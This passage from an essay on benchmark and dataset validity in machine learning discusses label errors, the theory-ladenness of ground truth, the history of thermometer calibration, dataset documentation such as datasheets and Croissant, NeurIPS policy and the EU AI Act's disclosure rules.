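In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to benchmarks that researchers treat as tests of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through rooms of particular things, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combines nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive.

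Raji and colleagues object to treating these tasks as a measure of "language understanding", or 1,000 categories of photograph as a measure of "vision". Every dataset comes from a particular time and place and serves particular purposes, so none can represent an ability in general. GLUE could add a tenth task, but nobody could judge what was still missing, because nobody has a list of everything language understanding involves. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing methods on a specific task. They are therefore criticizing the benchmark's name and the conclusions people draw from it, and a more modest name would answer much of the criticism.

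Bean and colleagues tried to find out how common such problems are. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". That left 2,189 papers. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered questions about each.

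They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever datasets were easy to obtain, and another 27% did so for part of the benchmark. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

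Using convenient data can make a benchmark invalid even if all its answers are correct. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, who may not use calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Researchers often reuse these questions to test language models. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on them wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

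The review has weaknesses too. Two people separately reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a measure related to kappa, so individual percentages could easily be off by several points. The finding that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area isn't very informative, because a paper judged on many criteria will usually fail one. And a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued for it. The review is therefore better evidence that papers don't give readers reasons to trust a benchmark than that the benchmarks are bad.

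A benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, though models have probably seen some of its questions in training. They are less satisfied with its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

### What a wrong answer tests

When a model's answer differs from the label, the benchmark counts it as the model's error. But the mismatch alone doesn't show what went wrong, for a reason the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist can't test a hypothesis on its own, because predicting the outcome of an experiment also requires other theories and assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these other assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

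Duhem's example was the speed of light in water. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many physicists concluded that light isn't made of particles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted Newton's system of assumptions as a whole, including those about how water attracts the particles, and that someone might have kept the idea that light is made of particles and changed the other assumptions.

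For one item in a benchmark, let $C$ mean that the model answers correctly, $L$ that the label is correct, and $R$ that the scoring program works properly. If all three hold, and the question has only one right answer, the model's answer will match the label. So if it doesn't match, all we can conclude is

$$\neg C \lor \neg L \lor \neg R,$$

that is, at least one of the three is false. Benchmarks settle the matter by convention. They take $L$ and $R$ as given, which leaves only $\neg C$, and the model gets the blame.

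The convention of counting every mismatch with a label as a model error makes sense when models are weak and labels are good, because most mismatches will then be model errors. It makes less sense as models improve, because wrong labels cause a growing share of the mismatches.

In the catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, a recent crater is labelled "not fresh" if no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact. A model that answers "fresh" is right about the crater, but its answer is scored as an error. If researchers blame the model instead of the data and train it to make fewer such errors, it can improve only by learning to guess where cameras had pointed earlier, which would make it worse at recognising recent impacts.

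Looking at more mismatches between the model and the labels wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone would need independent evidence about the crater, such as another spacecraft's archive. Volkov and colleagues did something similar when they traced a snake photograph to the biologist in Utah.

### Theory in the data

Duhem's argument assumes that the dataset contains claims that could be false. People who think that data simply record the world may not look for such claims. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls their view the **theory-free ideal**. It holds that science should minimise or even eliminate its reliance on theory, and that machine learning makes this possible by finding patterns in raw data. Andrews counts any prior knowledge or concept of the thing under study as theory.

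The main argument against the ideal is that machine learning needs assumptions. It generalises from observed examples to unobserved ones, which is induction. Since David Hume, philosophers have recognised that observations justify such a generalisation only when combined with some assumption about how the unobserved cases relate to the observed ones.

Mathematicians have proved related results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose every picture in a collection is labelled "cat" or "dog", and a model has seen all but two of the labels. The missing labels could be cat-cat, cat-dog, dog-cat or dog-dog. Whatever the model predicts, it will get both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the other, an average of one out of two. It can do better than chance only if some cases are more likely than others, for instance because similar pictures tend to have similar labels.

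Andrews compares two applications to show that the ideal also does harm. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, relies heavily on biology. It compares related proteins from different species, because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together during evolution, and part of its training penalises impossible chemical bonds. The other application compresses measurements of gene activity in many cells into a two-dimensional plot, in which researchers look for groups of cells. They favour the method partly because it seems free of human preconceptions. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on data whose shape they already knew, and found that the plot hid that shape and showed groups that weren't in the data.

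Two cases can't show that the ideal causes failures, and these two also differ in whether results can be checked. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with protein structures from laboratory experiments, and they showed its success in CASP14, a public competition. Researchers who plot gene activity usually have no correct answer to compare with. The lack of a test may explain the bad results just as well as the lack of theory does.

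Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, disagree with part of this picture, arguing that building a machine-learning model is mostly indifferent to theories about its subject, although the model still depends on theory in a weaker sense. An engineer can train the same network on photographs of rashes or of craters without knowing dermatology or geology, because dermatologists and geologists have already put their knowledge into the labels. Andrews makes a similar point about applied machine learning, where much of the work of interpreting the data is finished before the modeller sees it. If both sides are right, whoever trains the model is often poorly placed to notice that a label depends on a questionable theory.

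### "Constructed" and "situated"

Högberg and colleagues go further than Andrews in arguing that people construct every ground truth, and that none is a neutral record of natural facts. Somebody has to choose the instrument, the experts and the categories, and different choices would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They propose the concept of **situated reliability**, which means that a ground truth is reliable only in a given context. The concept is a reason to ask where and for what purpose a dataset, or a model trained on it, can be trusted, rather than a number to report alongside accuracy.

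They answer four objections. The first is that datasets are the best available representations of natural facts, and so aren't constructed. They reply that anyone who looks at how a dataset is made will see that other choices would have given other results. This shows that alternatives exist, but not that they are equally good, so a dataset can be constructed and still be the best representation available.

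Another objection treats the expert as always right, or as a neutral sensor. In reply, they cite evidence that medical specialists disagree with one another and with their own earlier assessments. This evidence answers anyone who thinks experts are infallible, but it doesn't show that there is no fact for them to get wrong. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a lump is cancer, and a biopsy may then prove one of them right.

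Högberg and colleagues argue that nothing can eliminate the dependence on choices, not even more data or more kinds of data, which some people expect to solve the problem. That is true of categories, because a million more mushrooms labelled "edible" or "poisonous" wouldn't bring back the lost category "unknown". But more data can make some choices matter much less. If spacecraft had photographed all of Mars every year, far fewer fresh craters would have the wrong label.

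A final objection is that documenting all these choices takes too much work. Högberg and colleagues reply that the work is necessary for meaningful and reliable ground truths. This reply is too general, because researchers need to know how much they would gain from the work in a particular case. A team that only wants to know which of two very different network designs is better may gain little, given how well rankings on ImageNet have held up. Högberg and colleagues give a better answer elsewhere in the paper, where they suggest weighing the cost of extra datasets against the harm from overestimating a model.

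*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* raises the question of whether a construction can be objective, which the paper's replies don't settle. A thermometer is a construction too. People chose the liquid, the glass and the points to mark 0 and 100, and they could have chosen differently, as Fahrenheit did. But once they have made the thermometer, they can't choose what it reads. Daston and Galison argue that no science can do without "working objects", which are standard specimens, images or procedures that stand in for the variety of nature. So if being constructed were enough to stop something from being objective, no scientific measurement would be objective.

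Whether a dataset's labels are objective depends less on whether people made the dataset than on whether anything besides their choices can show that a label is wrong. The digit a writer meant to write can show that an MNIST label is wrong, and a biopsy can show that a scan was wrongly labelled "malignant". It is less clear that anything can show that a comment was wrongly labelled "toxic", because whether a comment is toxic depends partly on how people react to it. But a dataset's makers can turn that label into a factual claim by stating whose reaction they mean. For example, a survey could test whether most adults in Ohio would find the comment toxic.

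Situated reliability holds up well against this argument. A mercury thermometer doesn't work below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, but we still treat its readings at room temperature as objective. Stating the conditions under which an instrument or a benchmark works makes its results more trustworthy. "Situated" is therefore compatible with "objective" in all four senses, provided the claim stays within the stated conditions. The contrast in the paper's title is too strong, but the paper's advice doesn't depend on it.

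### Leaving something unquestioned

A more general defence of taking datasets as given is that any inquiry must leave something unquestioned if it is to finish, so machine learning can't be faulted for doing so. To check ImageNet's labels, for example, Volkov and colleagues' annotators consulted websites about animals. A sceptic could ask who checked the websites, then who checked the biologists who identified the specimens, and so on forever.

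Ludwig Wittgenstein and Karl Popper each made a version of this argument. In *On Certainty*, notes from around 1950, Wittgenstein compared the things we don't doubt to the hinges of a door, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, even though they haven't reached solid ground.

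Every inquiry leaves something unquestioned, so researchers can't be expected to verify everything before they use a dataset. But different inquiries can leave different things unquestioned, so this argument isn't enough to defend taking a particular dataset as given. One researcher can take ImageNet's labels as given to compare two models, while another checks those labels and takes the source websites as given.

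Most labels are also poor candidates for hinges. Wittgenstein's examples include the belief that the earth existed long before one's own birth. Somebody who seriously doubted that would have trouble trusting any book or instrument that might settle the question. But one can doubt that a picture in ImageNet shows a horned viper without doubting anything else. Popper's image suits datasets better, because builders can drive the piles deeper to support something heavier. Similarly, labels that are reliable enough for comparing two models may need to be more reliable for use in a hospital.

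### How thermometers improved

If the regress argument is right and every check relies on another unchecked standard, it isn't obvious how checking could improve anything. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang answers this with the history of temperature measurement.

Early scientists marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal steps. They were assuming that the liquid inside expands evenly, which they couldn't check without already having a reliable way to measure temperature. The assumption failed for some liquids. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agreed at 0 and 100, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read about 44 and the water one about 26.

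People at first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Later they used thermometers to correct those feelings. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The thermometer gives one reading, and people came to trust it over their hands.

In the eighteenth century, investigators also used thermometers marked by the boiling point of water to discover that boiling water was an unreliable standard. Even at the same pressure, water boils at somewhat different temperatures depending on the vessel and on how much air is dissolved in it. The temperature of the steam above the water was steadier, so in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using steam to mark the upper point on thermometers.

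In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and scientists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

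Chang calls this process **epistemic iteration**. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn more, and then correct the standard with what they have learned. Chang compares this to a man whose glasses have scratches too fine for him to see without wearing them. He can see the scratches if he puts the glasses on and looks in a mirror.

Something similar already happens with datasets. Northcutt and colleagues used models trained on imperfect labels to find errors in labels of the same kind. ImageNetV2 comes close to Regnault's test. Two test sets made in nearly the same way should give a model the same accuracy, but ImageNetV2 and the original ImageNet test set gave different accuracies, although they ranked the models in almost the same order. ImageNet therefore works more like a thermoscope than a thermometer. The thermoscope, the earlier instrument, showed which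 of two things was hotter but had no reliable scale.

The comparison with thermometers has limits. Better thermometers gradually came to agree because they all respond to the same physical quantity, but annotators in different countries may never agree about which comments are toxic, however carefully they work. A model that learned the annotators' mistakes may also fail to flag them as mistakes.

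Iteration also requires people to give up the old standard when a better one becomes available. Thermometer makers eventually switched to steam, but hardly any of the newer models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey used the cleaned version of ImageNet.

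## Practices that make dataset decisions visible and testable

Asking a dataset's makers to describe what they did is easier than getting researchers to switch to a better dataset, because a description doesn't change anyone's scores.

### Describing the dataset

In electronics, even a simple capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating conditions and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset have one too. Their datasheet has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), including one that asks why the dataset was made. For Adult, the answer would have been to demonstrate a program for visualising data. Knowing this might have made researchers hesitate before using Adult to test fairness.

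*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) describes a team that filmed people assembling IKEA furniture to train models that recognise body positions. Most of the people were computer science students in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women, because the team couldn't afford to recruit more widely. An existing program for detecting body positions did worse on the women. A few lines describing who was filmed can't fix this, but someone who reads them will know to check the results for women separately.

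Gebru and colleagues also meant datasheets to change what dataset makers do. They want makers to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change the plan, and they oppose automating the answers because that would remove the need to think. They are clear that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that it measures the right thing. Readers can use it to see what premises (1) and (2) rest on, but somebody still has to test them.

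Good documentation of a whole dataset can also hide problems in one part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries and four languages, and found its documentation otherwise exemplary. But annotators' agreement on the Kenyan part was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.13. Anyone testing a model on Kenyan posts needs that figure, and the general description doesn't include it. Dataset makers could fix this with little effort by reporting agreement for each language.

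### Forms that software can read

Datasheets are prose, so a program can't easily search them or check whether they are complete. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a standard format that programs can read. A Croissant file records a dataset's name, version and source files, and how to interpret its contents, so that common training software can load the data directly. A "responsible AI" extension adds fields for details such as how people collected and labelled the data, and what biases and limitations it has.

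NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, made Croissant metadata files compulsory for new datasets in 2025. Croissant's Responsible AI extension was optional that year, and few authors used it. For papers due in May 2026, the conference also required a minimal set of the extension's fields. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) says that this requirement should reduce misuse and misleading conclusions, and that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset without the required fields.

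Papers often leave out the information that Croissant's responsible-AI fields record. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill in all 30 Croissant fields for 602 dataset papers. More than 99% of the papers gave a name, a description and a creator, and more than 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% reported when the data had been collected. In the 102 papers for which people checked the model's entries, the information was missing for 36% of the responsible-AI entries, compared with 12% of the basic ones.

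Language models could save authors much of the work of filling in these forms. People who checked model-written entries judged them fully correct 83% of the time, but they saw each entry before reading the paper, so they may have been lenient. The systems that Arda and colleagues tested did worst on long answers that draw on several parts of a paper, such as how the data was collected. Automatic drafting also removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted, although this doesn't affect a reader who only needs a correct date.

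### Whether completed forms change anything

After the 2025 conference, 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered a NeurIPS survey. Among the authors, 63% rated the hosting and metadata rules as effective or very effective at raising quality standards, and 58% thought the new requirements had led to fairer or more thorough reviews. Among the reviewers, 69% found the automatic reports based on the metadata useful.

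These figures show that most respondents didn't mind the forms and many liked them. But the 155 reviewers who responded were only about 6% of the track's 2,680, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. The survey also covered reviewing papers, not what researchers do with a dataset after reading its form. Discouragingly, 11% of the respondents had judged datasets from the papers alone, without opening the data.

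*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), a review for the human–computer interaction conference CHI, covers 59 publications on documenting datasets, 51 of which proposed a tool or framework. Some designers wanted to make dataset makers reflect, some wanted to help users inspect the data, and others wanted to repair records that were already messy. Few offered evidence that their tool achieved its aim, although a handful of studies tested whether such tools prompt reflection.

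The review names four habits of designers that may keep people from using the tools. Designers disagree about what documentation is for, make tools too general for any particular workplace, overlook how much work the tools require, and put off fitting them into existing systems. Thirty of the 51 proposals didn't mention consulting the people who would use the tools, and only two described building users' views into the design.

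Whether completed forms change how researchers use datasets is still mostly unknown. They may not, because people often ignore warnings they could easily find. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues mention a clinical trial with falsified data that other papers were still citing approvingly eleven years after its retraction. Researchers could settle part of the question by giving two groups of engineers the same flawed dataset, but only one group a datasheet, and counting how many in each notice the flaw or choose other data.

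### Publishing corrections

Revising a benchmark is more demanding than describing it, because a revision changes the scores. A careful revision has a version number and a public list of corrections, with the old label, the new label and the evidence for each change. Other people can then dispute a correction, and the next version can reverse it.

Tools for recording a dataset's errors and versions already exist. Gebru and colleagues' "Datasheets for Datasets" includes questions about whether there is a list of errors, how users will hear about updates, and whether old versions will stay available. The Croissant metadata format has fields for versions and snapshots. If the papers that used different numbers of rows from the Adult dataset had each named an exact version, readers would at least have known that the data differed.

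Inviting the public to report errors isn't enough to find them all. Humanity's Last Exam kept many wrong answers even though its organisers offered rewards for finding them. People presumably report only the errors they notice, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the items nobody has reported.

The usual objection to revising a benchmark is that new scores can't be compared with old ones. This is a real problem, and a conversion formula won't solve it. Relabelling ImageNet raised GPT-5.4's score far more than EVA-02's, so adding the same number of points to every old score would have been wrong.

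Researchers could publish each model's answer to every test item along with its score. When only the labels change, anyone could rescore the old answers in seconds, without access to the models. If the questions change too, as some did in the corrected versions of BIRD and Humanity's Last Exam, the models have to answer those questions again. For models that no longer exist, the scores on the old version remain as a record.

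### Labelling more than once

A cheaper time to catch mistakes is before release, by having several people label each item. Suppose a task has two categories and each annotator is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If one person labels 10,000 items, about 1,000 labels will be wrong. With a majority vote of three, the error rate is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 280 wrong labels. This doesn't take three times the work. Two people can label everything, and a third only has to look at the 18% of items on which they disagree. That takes 21,800 judgements instead of 30,000 and gives the same result.

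The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. But three people who can't tell a sidewinder from a horned viper may all give the same wrong label. For this reason, ReImageNet's makers revised their instructions as well as repeating their labels.

Repeated labelling can also show that a question is unclear. Arda and colleagues got at least three ratings for each of 3,060 entries in their Croissant forms, and a majority vote settled 95% of them. But for the field "publisher", agreement was slightly worse than chance (−0.09 on a measure related to kappa). Some annotators took the word to mean the website hosting the dataset, some the conference, and others the authors' employer, a disagreement that using one annotator per entry would have hidden.

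### Scoring under several ground truths

When more than one set of labels is defensible, a **sensitivity test** scores the same models against each set and reports how the scores and ranking change. Chew and colleagues offer a diagnostic that helps decide when this is worthwhile. It checks whether the annotators' answers look like noisy readings of one shared truth or whether individual annotators differ systematically.

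An invented example shows what a reader gains. Five annotators label 1,000 comments as toxic or harmless. All five agree that 500 are harmless and 100 are toxic. They disagree on the other 400, of which 100 get one vote for "toxic", 100 get two, 100 get three and 100 get four. Three models score as follows.

| Model (invented) | Toxic if at least three say so | Toxic if anyone says so | Only comments on which all five agree |
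|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.8% (1st) | 78.8% (2nd) | 98.0% (1st) |
| B | 84.4% (2nd) | 88.4% (1st) | 96.5% (2nd) |
| C | 81.0% (3rd) | 74.0% (3rd) | 90.0% (3rd) |

With all three columns, a reader can see that C is the worst model under every rule, but that the choice between A and B depends on the purpose. A children's forum moderator who wants to remove anything that even one person in five finds toxic should choose B, while a newspaper that removes only what most readers object to should choose A. Most papers would print only the first column, and a reader would conclude that A is the best model and is 91% accurate.

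The ranking of A and B reverses because of the 200 comments with one or two votes for "toxic". A labels 40 of these toxic, and B labels 120. Under the majority rule, all 200 count as harmless, so A is right on 160 and B on 80. Under the stricter rule, they all count as toxic, so A is right on 40 and B on 120.

All three columns use the same votes and the same model answers, so adding them takes only a few lines of code if the dataset's makers kept the individual votes. Scoring models against the full distribution of votes also requires those individual votes. Comparing labels made under different instructions, or by people in different countries, takes more work because it needs a new round of annotation. Authors could pick the rules that make their own model look better, so they should name the rules, and say who would want each one, before running the test.

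There is less research on this than on documentation, but EVA-02's very different scores on the relabelled versions of ImageNet show that the choice of labels can matter. The scoring method can matter too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) kept the labels fixed and changed how a program reads the answers to multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Google's model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the program searched its written reply for an answer, and 86.6% when it compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The paper doesn't consider either method better in general. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a datasheet for evaluations, which would record such choices.

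The effect of a dataset decision can also be small. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators' votes on shop products, combined them in different ways, and trained classifiers on the resulting labels. Compared with majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, which gives reliable annotators more weight, raised F1 scores by 1.2 to 1.8 points for one type of classifier and changed them by less than a point for another. F1 combines how many of a category's members a model finds with how often it is right when it names that category. The test labels stayed the same, so the experiment didn't measure how much scores would move if those labels changed too. A result like this is still useful because it lets a researcher show that a decision hardly matters.

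### What a conference rewards

Researchers will do little of this work if they can't publish it. NeurIPS started a "Datasets and Benchmarks" paper track in 2021 and renamed it "Evaluations and Datasets" in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) explained that what researchers measure, and under which assumptions, often determines their conclusions as much as the model's design does, and that disagreements frequently come from differences in how people evaluate models.

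Under the new scope, the NeurIPS call for papers invites audits, negative results, and comparisons showing that different evaluation designs lead to different conclusions. The table above would count as such a comparison. A paper doesn't have to introduce a dataset or beat an earlier score, but authors who do introduce a dataset have to say what claims it can support and under what assumptions. This means arguing for premise (2) of the benchmark argument instead of leaving it implicit.

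This change partly fixes the incentives, since a researcher who spends months tracing a dataset's history now has an obvious place to send the paper. But the track already welcomed audits under its old name, so the change is partly one of emphasis. Authors who submitted under the new rules got their decisions only in late September 2026, so it is too early to know whether habits will change.

### What the law requires

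The most demanding remedy is to require disclosure by law, as the European Union's AI Act does. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they trained them on. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, a six-page form in three parts. The first part covers the company and the model, the second covers the sources of the data (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, users and synthetic data), and the third covers respecting copyright holders' wishes and removing illegal content.

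The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office couldn't enforce it until a year later. Models already on the market when it began have until August 2027 to comply. In January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search, Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries, none from the major developers. By August there were 39, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By then the EU could fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement prompted many of the summaries.

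The AI Accountability Lab gave most of the companies' disclosures about their training data a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. Most companies named Common Crawl as a source without saying which snapshots they had used, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and a regulator might be more lenient. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August 2026.

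Even a perfect summary under the EU's template would leave out most of the decisions that matter here. The template's questions about processing concern copyright and illegal content, so a company could answer them all without mentioning a quality classifier or how annotators settled their disagreements. The duty to publish a summary also covers training data but not the test sets behind published scores. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) similarly argues that the EU's law and a comparable California law reveal what is in a dataset but not the practices and reasons behind it. However, the EU's law mainly serves other purposes, such as helping copyright holders enforce their rights.

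### Cost and box-ticking

Documenting a dataset takes time. One study in Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues' review found that creating a template for FactSheets, IBM's version of a datasheet, took between 6 and 24 hours. Gebru and colleagues note that a datasheet can also expose a company to legal risk. It may be unclear who should write the datasheet, because, as Orr and Crawford point out, no one person in a large project knows every step.

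Documenting a popular dataset still takes little work compared with the benefit. If its makers spend 24 hours on a datasheet and 100 papers use the data, that is less than 15 minutes per paper, far less than each team would need to reconstruct the dataset's history. A short form is enough for a dataset that hardly anyone will use again. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for Adult and two other popular datasets and brief descriptions of the rest. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues object that the brief format drops the questions meant to make people reflect, but that loss is acceptable if the alternative is no description at all.

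The more serious worry is that people will fill in the forms without thinking, which would still satisfy a rule that only requires an answer in every field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, reports that practitioners share this worry, and the AI Accountability Lab accuses most of the companies it graded of box-ticking.

Forms are harder to fill in with empty answers if they ask for facts that somebody else can check. An author can respond to "Describe the limitations of your dataset" with a paragraph that would fit any dataset. Questions such as "Which Common Crawl snapshots did you use?", "How many people labelled each item?" and "What was their agreement in each language?" have short answers, and even an uninterested author can answer them usefully. If the dataset includes the individual votes, a reader can also recompute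 the agreement and check the author's figure.
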